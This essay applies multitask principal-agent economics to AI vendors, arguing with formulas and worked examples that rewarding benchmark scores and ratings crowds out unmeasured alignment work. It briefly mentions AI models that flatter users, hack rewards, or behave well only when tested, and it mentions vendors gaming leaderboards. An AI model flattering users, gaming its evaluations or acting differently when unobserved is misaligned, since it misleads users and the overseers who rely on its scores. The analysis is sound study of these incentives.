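# Multitask principal-agent theory and AI vendors' effort on what buyers can measure

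## Buyers, AI vendors and what each can see

Multitask principal-agent theory is a branch of economics that studies how people divide their effort when someone else rewards only part of what they do. The principal wants work done and rewards it, while the agent does the work and chooses how much effort to put into each part. The theory's best-known result is that when the principal can measure only some tasks, rewarding those tasks more strongly can draw effort away from the others, sometimes so much that the principal would do better to pay a flat wage.

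Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the problem with a then-current dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of linking pay to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good speech and writing, and to drill the narrow skills that standardised exams test. The standard economic models included only one task, so they could not represent the opponents' concern. When an agent has several tasks, incentive pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well.

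A company that trains an AI model and sells access to it (a vendor) may be in a similar position. Its buyers include subscribers, firms that build products on the model, and public agencies. Buyers can look up the model's test scores, time its answers, and find out whether users like it. It is much harder for them to find out whether the model admits that it failed at a task, or follows its instructions when nobody reads the log. If sales depend on scores, speed and ratings, the vendor has a reason to work on those and neglect the rest.

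Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss a case closer to this market. Homeowners who hire a contractor to remodel a house seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and disruptive and such bonuses are common in commercial construction. They favour the explanation that commercial work is more standardised, so commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. A homeowner who pays for punctuality cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and would get less of them. (They concede another possible explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which would void a deadline.) On this account, a buyer can safely reward one thing more strongly when the buyer can check the others well. Most AI buyers, unlike the homeowner, negotiate no bonus at all. They reward a vendor by subscribing or renewing, and penalise it by leaving.

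### Effort, measures and alignment

A vendor's effort is anything scarce that it can put into one task or another, such as researchers' time, computing power, training data, or the weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A performance measure is an observable result that depends on effort and usually also on luck. Incentive strength, written α, is how much the agent's reward rises with one more unit of measured performance. For example, α is $20 per point for a teacher who earns a salary plus $20 for every point on the class average, and zero for a teacher on a flat salary. For an AI vendor, α is not written in any contract but is the extra revenue from scoring one more point on a test or rising one place in a ranking.

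The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Here, an "alignment property" is narrower. It means one feature of a model's behavior, such as honesty or staying within its instructions, that matters to users or third parties even when nobody is checking. A model that behaves well only when tested lacks the property, even though it scores well.

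Three kinds of measure are common in the market for AI models: benchmarks, user-preference leaderboards and thumbs-up ratings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to fix, with a standard scoring method. Its headline score is usually a plain average over the tasks. A user-preference leaderboard ranks models by votes. On Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), a user types a request, two models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings that predict how often one model will beat another. A vendor's rank therefore depends on its rivals' progress as well as its own, as Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) point out in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. A thumbs-up rating is a click on a button beneath a single answer in a chat product. The vendor receives these clicks, but the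 public does not see them. They record whether the user liked the answer at that moment, not whether it was true.

Buyers rely on such figures because they have little else to go on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it, as with many car repairs. Published scores serve as a proxy for that quality, and they reach buyers both directly and through news coverage. The vendor also knows what data it trained the model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information never leaves the company. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training, but the vendor, unlike the buyer, knows how much effort it put into finding out.

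### The buyer and the vendor, the vendor and the model

Writers on AI have applied principal-agent theory to two relationships that are easy to confuse, one between buyer and vendor and the other between vendor and model. The buyer rewards the vendor with money, while the vendor's reward to the model is a number that an algorithm uses during training to adjust the model's behaviour.

| Setting | Principal | Agent | Reward | Valuable but hard to measure |
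|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | School authority | Teacher | Pay that rises with test scores | Curiosity, creative thinking |
| Market for AI | Buyer | Vendor | Sales and renewals | Honesty, staying within instructions |
| Training | Vendor | Model | Numerical training reward | Whatever the reward function omits |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the teacher example to training. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for accommodating other drivers, so a strong reward for speed may crowd out cooperative driving. They also note that a teacher has her own interests, whereas the designer sets the machine's goal, so conflict arises only because the goal the designer wrote down differs from the one intended. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking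 as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, also treat the model as the agent and explicitly set aside the relation between user and provider.

The multitask argument about AI vendors concerns the relationship between buyer and vendor, so evidence about training bears on it only indirectly. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is an example. Wang and Huang trace it to human raters who struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. A vendor could end up with a sycophantic model this way while trying hard to avoid it. Another vendor might know that its model flatters people and leave it alone because flattered users renew. Only the second vendor fits the argument, because it is responding to its buyers. Thumbs-up ratings make the two cases harder to tell apart, since the same click can inform a vendor about demand and also serve as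 training data.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) model a situation closer to the AI market, with an AI laboratory as the agent. The principal is a benchmark designer, who sets the weight of each item in the total score. The laboratory then decides how much to spend on pretraining (learning from very large bodies of text), fine-tuning with example answers, and reinforcement learning (practice that earns a reward). The paper argues that measuring a many-sided ability with a single index predictably shifts effort towards what the index covers and away from what people value. Unlike buyers, who each choose for themselves without coordination, the designer sets the weights for the good of society.

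### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument about vendors runs as follows.

1. Buyers reward what they can observe.
2. Buyers cannot observe alignment properties.
3. Effort on measured performance and effort on alignment compete, so that more of one makes the other more expensive.
4. Vendors respond to the reward at the margin: when one more unit of measured performance earns more, they put more effort into it.

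Therefore a stronger reward for measured performance moves a vendor's effort away from alignment.

The fairly modest conclusion is that a vendor does less alignment work than it would if scores, speed and ratings earned it less money. The vendor may still do some alignment work, and may even do more each year, since a vendor whose whole budget doubles may spend more on everything. The formal model expresses this comparison as an equation, but the four premises already show where it could fail.

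Buyers might not reward what they observe. They could choose on price, stay with a supplier out of habit, or pay extra for a vendor's reputation for care. Vendors do act as though benchmark scores attract buyers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that they advertise with benchmarks, but it also found that when scores rose by 5 to 18 points, the same developers did not merge code into their projects at a higher rate. A buyer who noticed this would have less reason to pay for a higher score. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, scores influence which model consumers adopt, but this is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding from sales records.

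The premise about observation would fail if a buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, could measure alignment well enough to pay for it. Developers can compare models on safety benchmarks, but these benchmarks test different things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) contrasts R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe conduct in stored records of AI agents' actions, with AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks itself. A good score on one may not predict a good score on the other. Ordinary benchmarks can miss a fault altogether. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

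How much buyers can observe also varies. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how much to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. They adjusted in the right direction over time, but still relied too much on AI when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure of quality helped them avoid the bad systems. The premise that buyers cannot observe quality may therefore hold only weakly for buyers who have some information.

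Alignment work and performance work can compete in two ways. Improving the product in one respect may make it worse in the other, as when a more cautious model refuses requests that a less cautious one would have handled. Or the two improvements may be compatible in the product but require the same engineers, computers and weeks. Bengio and colleagues report potential trade-offs of both sorts, between stronger safeguards and usefulness and between risk reduction and faster release. The premise that the two compete would be false if they helped each other, for example if training a model to follow instructions closely made it both more obedient and more useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in their classroom example. If teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, rewarding test scores becomes more attractive, because the reward then leads to more of both.

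A vendor's alignment work would not respond to market rewards if conviction or legal duty fixed how much of it the vendor did. Some unrewarded effort is not enough to refute the premise that vendors respond to rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus for it, and that workers in general may enjoy work up to a point. The premise depends on whether that effort falls when the reward for something else rises. Vendors do seem to pursue measured performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uncovered an undisclosed Chatbot Arena policy that let a small group of vendors test many variants in private and release only the best performer. Raman and colleagues found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail their competitors, though this might also be because laggards have easier gains left to make. They also found that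 developers keep distinct strengths, so a common ranking has not led every vendor to allocate effort in the same way.

Alignment work could fall short of the right level even if one of the premises failed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which the premises about observation and competition are both false. Downstream firms know how much the vendor has invested in safety, and that investment never makes the model less useful. The paper considers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophic ones. The firms bear the cost of these errors, so they will pay higher fees for a safer model. The vendor may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the value of its safety work through those fees. A shortfall in safety work therefore does not by itself confirm the multitask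 argument. Stronger evidence would be a fall in alignment effort when the reward for measured performance rises.

### Neglect and deceit

A teacher who stops setting essays to make time for test practice has neglected part of the job, but she has told no lies and her pupils' scores are real. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a teacher who faked her pupils' results. In 1989, a school in Greenville, South Carolina caught this ninth-grade teacher passing answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

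The distinction between neglect and deceit also applies to vendors. A vendor neglects alignment when it puts less effort into it, for example by testing honesty for two weeks instead of six, or by leaving a known fault until the next version so that it can improve speed first. It deceives when it makes a false claim about alignment, such as publishing a statement that a model passed a test it failed. A vendor can do one without the other, since it may neglect alignment and say so in its documentation, or work hard on alignment and still exaggerate the results.

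The multitask argument requires only that vendors neglect some of their work, not that they lie about it. In the theory, the agent makes no statements to the principal. It chooses how to divide its effort, and the principal sees some of the results. Evidence that a vendor is honest or dishonest therefore doesn't settle whether the argument is right. For the same reason, a law against false safety claims could stop every lie about alignment without changing how vendors divide their effort.

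## The Holmström–Milgrom model, with a worked example

The 1991 model expresses the choice between tasks as a calculus problem. A principal sets the terms of pay, anticipating how much effort the agent will then put into each task. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow any number of tasks and performance measures, but two tasks and one measure are enough for the argument about AI buyers and vendors. Task 1 is work on something the buyer can measure, such as a benchmark score, and task 2 is alignment work, which the buyer cannot measure. In the model, the two parties can tie pay to the measure by contract, which most AI buyers do not do.

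### Effort, cost and pay

The vendor chooses nonnegative effort levels t₁ and t₂ for two tasks. Together they bring the buyer a benefit B and cost the vendor C, both measured in money. C is everything the vendor gives up by working minus any satisfaction it gets from the work, so C can be negative. Each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before it.

Subscripts stand for rates of change. C₁ is the marginal cost of task 1, or the cost of one more unit of t₁, and B₁ is the benefit of that unit. C₁₁ is how fast C₁ rises as t₁ grows, and C₁₂ is how fast C₁ rises as t₂ grows. The premise that performance and alignment compete means that C₁₂ is positive, so more work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. Such tasks are substitutes in cost. They are complements in cost if C₁₂ is negative, because more work on one then lowers the marginal cost of the other.

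The buyer sees only a score, x = t₁ + ε, and neither effort directly. The random error ε is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The buyer pays αx + β, where α is the incentive strength and β is a fixed fee.

A buyer that could observe B would not need the score. It could make the vendor the residual claimant, who keeps the gains and bears the losses left after everyone else is paid, so the vendor would care about both tasks as much as the buyer does. Holmström and Milgrom allow for a principal who never observes B well enough to do this. A buyer of AI may be in that position if it cannot tell, even after a year's use, how much harm a model's mistakes have done.

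Because the score depends partly on luck, so does the vendor's pay. The number r measures how much the vendor dislikes this uncertainty. Under the model's assumptions about preferences and error, an uncertain income is worth its average minus a risk premium of ½rα²σ². If luck typically moves the class average by 5 points, it typically moves the pay of the teacher who earns $20 a point by $100. If r is 0.001 per dollar, she would give up $5 to avoid that uncertainty. At $40 a point she would give up $20, because doubling the incentive quadruples the premium.

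The vendor's payoff is therefore αt₁ + β − C − ½rα²σ². The buyer does not mind risk and on average receives B − αt₁ − β. When the two are added, the payments cancel and leave the total surplus:

B − C − ½rα²σ²

The fixed fee only divides this surplus between the two parties, so both can gain from the α that makes it largest. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) remarks that the parties share an interest in the best contract in the model, but not necessarily in practice.

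Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that risk aversion is not essential, because a similar conflict arises with a risk-neutral agent when the principal cannot observe the benefit well. They were discussing sales agencies that are themselves large firms, but the point matters here too, since a large company may care little about the risk in a test score. The worked example below sets r to zero, and a strong incentive still does damage.

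### How the vendor responds

Given α, the vendor increases t₁ until one more unit would cost it as much as that unit earns. Alignment work earns nothing, so the vendor increases t₂ until one more unit would cost it nothing on balance. These two first-order conditions hold whenever both efforts are above zero:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

Under the condition C₂ = 0, a vendor that cares about honesty for its own sake still does alignment work, and it stops when the satisfaction from one more unit of work no longer exceeds the trouble.

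If α rises slightly, the vendor does more of task 1. If the tasks are substitutes in cost, this raises the marginal cost of alignment, C₂, above zero, and the vendor cuts t₂ until C₂ returns to zero. Each extra unit of t₁ reduces t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The numerator is how much C₂ rises with each extra unit of t₁, and the denominator is how much C₂ falls with each unit of t₂ the vendor cuts.

### The best incentive when only one task is measurable

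When each task's cost is independent of the other, the buyer can treat task 1 as if it were the whole job. The best incentive is then

α = B₁ / (1 + rσ²C₁₁)

With no risk cost, the buyer would pay exactly what the task is worth, α = B₁. It pays less if the vendor is more risk-averse, if the score is noisier, or if C₁₁ is large, meaning that effort hardly responds to pay.

When the tasks affect each other's cost and the buyer cannot measure task 2 at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is

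α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The formula follows from asking what happens to total surplus when α rises just enough to bring out one more unit of t₁. The buyer gains B₁ and the vendor bears a cost of α, since C₁ = α, for a net gain of B₁ − α. Alignment work falls by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. Each of those units was worth B₂ to the buyer and, because C₂ = 0, the vendor saves nothing by dropping it. The risk premium also grows. It rises by rσ²α for each unit of α, and an extra unit of t₁ requires α to go up by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂. At the best α, the gain and the two losses balance:

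B₁ − α − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ = α·rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Collecting the terms in α gives the formula.

The numerator is the value of one more unit of measured work minus the value of the alignment work it displaces. If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the subtraction becomes an addition and the buyer should reward task 1 more strongly than if it were the only task. The denominator is the discount for risk. In it, C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ measures how unresponsive t₁ is to incentives, as C₁₁ does in the one-task formula, but it allows for the vendor adjusting t₂ at the same time. That adjustment makes t₁ more responsive, whether the tasks are substitutes or complements.

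Even when a task is valuable and measured without noise (σ² = 0), the buyer may do best not to reward it. If the alignment work displaced is worth more than the measured work gained, the formula gives a negative α, which is a penalty for scoring well. A vendor that could freely lower its own score would do so to escape the penalty, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the buyer's best choice is then to set α to zero.

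### Why the buyer's cross-effect is missing

The formula contains C₁₂ but not B₁₂, the rate at which one task becomes more valuable to the buyer as the other increases. For example, a model that can run a company's accounts is worth much more if it also reports its own mistakes, so capability and honesty are complements for the buyer.

The vendor, however, compares its own costs with its pay, not with B, so only C determines how it shifts effort when α changes. If a buyer values honesty more in a capable model than in a weak one, the vendor's costs stay the same and it divides its effort as before. B₁₂ still matters indirectly because it affects the values of B₁ and B₂ at the efforts the vendor chooses, and the formula uses those values. Unlike a change in the sign of C₁₂, though, it cannot reverse the vendor's response.

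This difference is easy to miss in discussions of AI. The claim that safety and usefulness go together may mean that customers want both, or that work on one makes the other cheaper for the vendor. A stronger reward for performance would also increase alignment work only in the second case.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only for illustration. Let one unit of either effort be worth 1 to the buyer, so that B = t₁ + t₂, and let the vendor's cost be

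C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + 0.5·t₁·t₂ − 0.8·t₂

The squared terms make each task progressively more expensive as the vendor does more of it. The term 0.5·t₁·t₂ makes the tasks substitutes in cost, with C₁₂ = 0.5. The last term represents the vendor's own wish to do alignment work, which it values at 0.8 per unit. The vendor is risk-neutral, so r = 0.

The vendor's two conditions become

t₁ + 0.5·t₂ = α and t₂ + 0.5·t₁ = 0.8

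Solving them gives t₁ = (α − 0.4)/0.75 and t₂ = 0.8 − 0.5·t₁, so each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of alignment work. At α = 1, t₁ is 0.6/0.75 = 0.80 and t₂ is 0.40. The buyer's benefit is 1.20, the vendor's cost is 0.40 + 0.16 − 0.32 = 0.24, and the surplus is 0.96.

| Incentive α | Measured work t₁ | Alignment work t₂ | Benefit B | Cost C | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
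| 0 (fixed pay) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.32 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 | −0.26 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 1.4 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 1.47 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The row for fixed pay needs a separate calculation, because the solution above would make t₁ negative. For a vendor already doing 0.8 units of alignment work, the first unit of measured work costs 0.4. The vendor therefore does no measured work until α exceeds 0.4, and any weaker incentive has the same effect as fixed pay.

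The formula gives α = 1 − 1 × 0.5/1 = 0.5, which matches the row with the highest surplus. The buyer should pay half of what the measured work is worth, even though neither side minds risk. Paying the full value would be right if task 1 were the whole job. But at α = 1, the last unit of measured work costs the vendor exactly what it is worth to the buyer, so it adds no surplus, and the half unit of alignment work it displaces is lost. Holmström makes the same point in general terms, that a slight cut from full incentives on an easily measured task loses nothing at the margin on that task and helps the other. In the example, cutting α from 1 to 0.9 raises the surplus from 0.96 to 1.02.

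The buyer's gross benefit keeps rising down the table, from 0.80 to 1.47, while the surplus falls by almost half. A buyer who looked only at what it received would think the strong incentive was working. The surplus falls because the vendor's cost rises by more than the benefit. The buyer ultimately has to cover that cost, because a vendor will not keep signing contracts that leave it worse off.

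If the buyer could instead observe both efforts and specify them in the contract, the best pair would be 0.13 units of measured work and 1.73 of alignment work, for a surplus of 1.63. An α of 0.5 already produces the right amount of measured work, so the whole 0.50 shortfall in surplus comes from missing alignment work. A weaker reward for performance can keep alignment work from shrinking, but in this example it cannot raise that work above the 0.80 units the vendor would do under fixed pay.

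The best incentive also yields only slightly more surplus than fixed pay, 1.127 against 1.120, and a small amount of risk would make fixed pay better. If rσ² were 0.1, the formula would give an α of about 0.47 and a surplus of 1.115, while fixed pay would still yield 1.120 because it exposes the vendor to no risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives. This vendor does no measured work unless α is above 0.4, so the risk premium does not shrink to zero as the amount of measured work does. The formula applies only to incentives strong enough to bring out some of both kinds of work, so the buyer must check fixed pay separately.

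### The same example with complements

If the term 0.5·t₁·t₂ in the vendor's cost becomes −0.5·t₁·t₂, more effort on one task lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. This might happen if the same training data improved both a model's accuracy and its honesty. The conditions are now t₁ − 0.5·t₂ = α and t₂ − 0.5·t₁ = 0.8, which give t₁ = (α + 0.4)/0.75 and t₂ = 0.8 + 0.5·t₁.

| Incentive α | Measured work t₁ | Alignment work t₂ | Total surplus |
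|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed pay) | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 3.36 |
| 1.4 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 3.52 |

Rewarding task 1 now raises t₂, even though the buyer pays nothing for alignment. Under the formula, the best incentive is 1.5, above the full value of the measured work, because each unit of measured work adds half a unit of alignment work. The rest of the example is unchanged, including the buyer's inability to see alignment, so the conclusion depends heavily on the sign of C₁₂. Theory alone cannot determine that sign for AI.

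### The vendor's unpaid motivation

In the first version of the example, the vendor does some alignment work only because of the 0.8 term. Without that term, it does none at any positive α, since nobody pays for alignment and measured work raises its cost. The vendor sets t₁ equal to α, so the surplus is α − ½α², which reaches its maximum of 0.50 at α = 1. Fixed pay produces no work and no surplus. The buyer should therefore reward this vendor's measured performance at full value, because there is no alignment work for the reward to displace.

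The multitask argument for weak incentives thus needs a vendor that would do some alignment work without being paid for it. Economists can usually ignore unpaid effort when they model a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain in a footnote that such models assume the agent does no work without incentive pay, and that this is harmless because the amount the agent would do anyway does not affect the best contract. With several tasks, that amount can matter a great deal because the buyer stands to lose it.

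In an AI company, the motivation could come from the founders' convictions or from the preferences of staff who would otherwise leave. The calculation is the same either way, provided the motivation stays at 0.8 when α changes. If a strong reward for scores also made the company care less about honesty, perhaps by changing whom it hires, the loss would be larger than the table shows.

### When the unmeasured task is essential

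In the worked example, a vendor that neglected alignment entirely would still produce something of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 covers jobs in which an agent who neglects the unmeasured task entirely produces nothing of value. They state it for the home-remodelling contractor, with punctuality as the measured task.

The proposition rests on three assumptions:

- The agent's cost depends only on its total effort. An hour on one task costs the same as an hour on the other, so the agent can move hours freely between them.
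- The agent is content to work up to some total, which may be called T, without any reward for results. Beyond T, more work is unpleasant.
- The unmeasured task is essential. If the agent puts nothing into it, the job is worth nothing to the principal, however much goes into the measured task.

Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the agent does not mind risk. The proof compares the cases where α is positive, zero and negative.

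With α at zero, the agent bears no risk, works for T hours and does not care how it splits them. It is therefore willing to adopt the split the principal asks for, which is the most valuable one. That split includes some of the essential task, so the job has positive value.

With α above zero, every hour moved from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the agent's expected pay without adding to its work, so the agent moves them all. The result is worse than under the fixed wage: the job is worth nothing because the essential task gets no effort, while the agent's effort still has a cost and its pay now carries risk.

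With α below zero, the agent avoids the measured task because doing it reduces its pay. It spends all its time on the essential task, but under a fixed wage the principal could ask for the same thing and get at least as many hours. A penalty therefore cannot beat the fixed wage either.

Any positive α, even a bonus of one cent, would move every hour to the measured task. In the worked example, by contrast, alignment work shrinks gradually as α rises and reaches zero only at α = 1.6. The sudden shift comes from the assumption that hours are perfectly interchangeable. An AI company may be somewhere in between, since some researchers and computers can switch between the two kinds of work more easily than others.

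Unpaid motivation is just as necessary here. If T were zero, a fixed wage would produce no work, and a positive α would produce only measured work, which is worth nothing without the essential task. The fixed wage would still be the best contract, but only because no contract of this kind could make the job worth doing. Homeowners can rely on fixed prices because most contractors take some care anyway, and the corresponding claim about AI holds only if vendors do some alignment work anyway.

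The agent must also be willing to follow the principal's preferred split. An indifferent contractor can ask the homeowner what she wants, but an AI vendor with millions of customers has no single person to ask, and it may have its own preferences about which alignment properties to work on.

Holmström also considers an essential task that the principal can measure only poorly, again with hours that are interchangeable between the two tasks. If the principal rewards the easily measured task, they must reward the essential task equally strongly, or the agent will abandon the essential one. Since rewarding a noisy measure exposes the agent to risk, both rewards have to be weak. As the measure of the essential task gets worse, both rewards shrink towards zero, which leads back to the fixed wage.

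### Why pay is a straight line

So far the vendor's pay has risen by the same amount for every extra point. Real contracts often include targets, bonuses and caps, so this straight-line rule may look like a mathematical convenience. It is not the best rule in a model where the agent chooses its effort just once. Holmström describes an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which the principal does almost perfectly by paying a fixed amount and severely punishing an extremely bad result. If results are normally distributed, such a result is overwhelming evidence that the agent slacked, so an agent who works hard is almost never punished.

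Holmström calls this solution extremely unrealistic and attributes it to the model giving the agent too few choices. For example, a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target can usually see how close she is. If the target is out of reach late in the month, she may delay sales to get a head start on the next month. She may do the same once she has reached the target. A straight-line commission gives her no reason to delay in either case, because every sale earns the same amount.

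Holmström and Milgrom (1987) proved this intuition in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In the version Holmström describes, the agent sells one unit or none in each of many periods and can adjust its effort in response to everything that has happened so far. The principal may base final pay on the whole history. The best scheme nevertheless pays the same bonus for every sale, whenever it occurred, and the agent works equally hard throughout. Final pay is therefore linear in total sales. The result requires that the agent's attitude to risk not change as it gets richer and that its cost of effort be equivalent to money.

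Holmstrom and Milgrom also analysed a continuous-time version, in which the agent controls the average direction of a randomly fluctuating total. It has the same solution as a much simpler problem in which pay is linear and the agent chooses effort only once. This is why they can say in 1991 that these two assumptions, their most questionable, exactly offset each other, though neither would be safe alone. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, later derived the continuous-time model as the limit of models with separate periods.

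The theorem explains why a principal might choose a straight-line rule, but it does not show that every reward an agent faces has that shape. A vendor that gains many customers by reaching first place on a leaderboard, but few by moving from ninth to eighth, faces a reward more like the salesperson's target.

### Limits of the model

Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where profits build up from steady effort. Piece rates and sales commissions are the natural cases. They admit to using it beyond these cases because it is easy to work with. AI companies make investments that may take years to pay off, so they are even further from the cases the model suits best.

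Holmström and Milgrom also note that Proposition 1, by assuming an agent can split its attention freely, makes all tasks equally good substitutes and rules out complements. Proposition 1 therefore cannot show whether alignment and performance compete, because it assumes that they do. The formula for α is more general and allows tasks to be either substitutes or complements. The model also keeps the agent on the same tasks throughout, and neither party learns during the work how difficult it is. Both restrictions matter in AI, where a vendor may discover a new kind of misbehaviour halfway through a project.

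The model assumes that the principal knows a lot before work begins. In the basic principal-agent setting that Holmström describes, the two parties know each other's preferences and hold the same beliefs about how effort affects results, so the principal can forecast what the agent will do without being able to see it. A buyer in the worked example would know that setting α to 1 reduces alignment work to 0.40, so it would choose a lower α and would never be misled by a high score. Actual buyers of AI do not know a vendor's costs or how much the vendor cares about alignment, so they may keep rewarding scores well past the point where the model's buyer would stop.

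## Noise, distortion and gaming in a performance measure

The score in the Holmström–Milgrom model, x = t₁ + ε, contains noise, or random error, because luck affects it. It is also distorted, meaning that what raises the score differs from what raises value. This is an extreme case of distortion because alignment work does not affect the score at all. Measures can also be open to gaming, which is effort that raises the measure without creating value.

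A car repair shop can have all three problems at once. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell an example from the economics literature in which a shop rewards its mechanics for completed repairs. The count is noisy if more cars break down in some weeks than in others. It is distorted because a reliable diagnosis, which the shop cannot easily measure, adds nothing to it. A mechanic can also game it by telling the owner of a sound car that it needs work. Averaging the count over a year would remove most of the noise, but not the distortion or the gaming. Similarly, running a benchmark ten times on the same model shows how much the score varies, but not whether the questions cover what buyers value.

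Employers appear to consider noise, distortion and gaming when they choose performance measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the bonus contracts of car dealership managers, using two indicators of risk, two of distortion and one of potential manipulation. Firms seemed to base the main bonus on the best available measure by these standards, and to use other measures to balance the manager's tasks. Unlike these dealerships, most AI buyers can't choose their measures and have to rely on scores that someone else publishes.

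### The angle between a measure and value

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. Baker's earlier *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that incentive pay misdirects effort when a measure tracks the principal's objective imperfectly. *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) calls such a measure incongruent. The agent tries only to improve the measure, so it may spend its effort on work of little or no value.

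Baker represents distortion as an angle. Suppose a vendor works on coding ability and on honesty about failed work. One more unit of coding work is worth 1 to the buyer, and one more unit of honesty work is worth 2. The gradient of value is therefore f = (1, 2), an arrow pointing towards the most valuable mix of work. A benchmark score rises by 2 points for a unit of coding work and 1 point for a unit of honesty work, so its gradient is g = (2, 1). The distortion is the angle θ between the two arrows. If θ is zero, paying for a higher score rewards the most valuable mix of work, and if θ is 90 degrees, it brings the buyer no value.

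Let the vendor's cost be ½(a₁² + a₂²), where a₁ is coding work and a₂ is honesty work, and let the buyer pay α per point. Setting marginal cost equal to marginal pay, as before, gives a₁ = 2α and a₂ = α. For any α, the vendor does twice as much coding work as honesty work, although the buyer would want the reverse.

To find the best α, write f·g for the sum of the products of matching entries (1×2 + 2×1 = 4) and |g|² for the sum of the squares of g (4 + 1 = 5). The buyer's benefit is α(f·g), the vendor's cost is ½α²|g|², and the risk premium is again ½rα²σ². Total surplus is largest when

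α = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

At that α, the surplus as a share of the best possible is

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

The factor cos²θ accounts for the loss from distortion, and the remaining factor accounts for the loss from noise. Without noise, the formula gives α = 4/5 = 0.8. The angle θ is about 37 degrees and cos²θ is 0.64, so even a score with no noise loses 36% of the possible surplus.

The example can include gaming as a third kind of effort, such as tuning the model to the benchmark's answer format. Suppose it adds 2 points per unit of effort, is worth nothing to the buyer, and costs the vendor as much as the other work. The gradients become f = (1, 2, 0) and g = (2, 1, 2).

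| Case | α | Coding | Honesty | Gaming | Average score | Value | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion or noise, g = f | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| Distorted | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | – | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.60 |
| Distorted and noisy (rσ² = 5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | – | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Distorted and gamed, same α | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Distorted and gamed, best α | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.89 |

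Noise leads the buyer to weaken the incentive, which halves both kinds of work but keeps their ratio the same. Distortion makes the ratio wrong. Gaming widens the angle to about 53 degrees. The vendor wastes effort on it, and the buyer responds by cutting α, which also reduces the useful work. In the last row, the average score is 4.0, the same as in the ungamed case, but the product is worth little more than half as much.

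A stronger reward never reduces honesty work here, because the vendor does no unpaid work and neither task affects the cost of the other. This differs from the crowding out that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The problem here is that a stronger reward buys more work in the wrong mix, at a rising cost.

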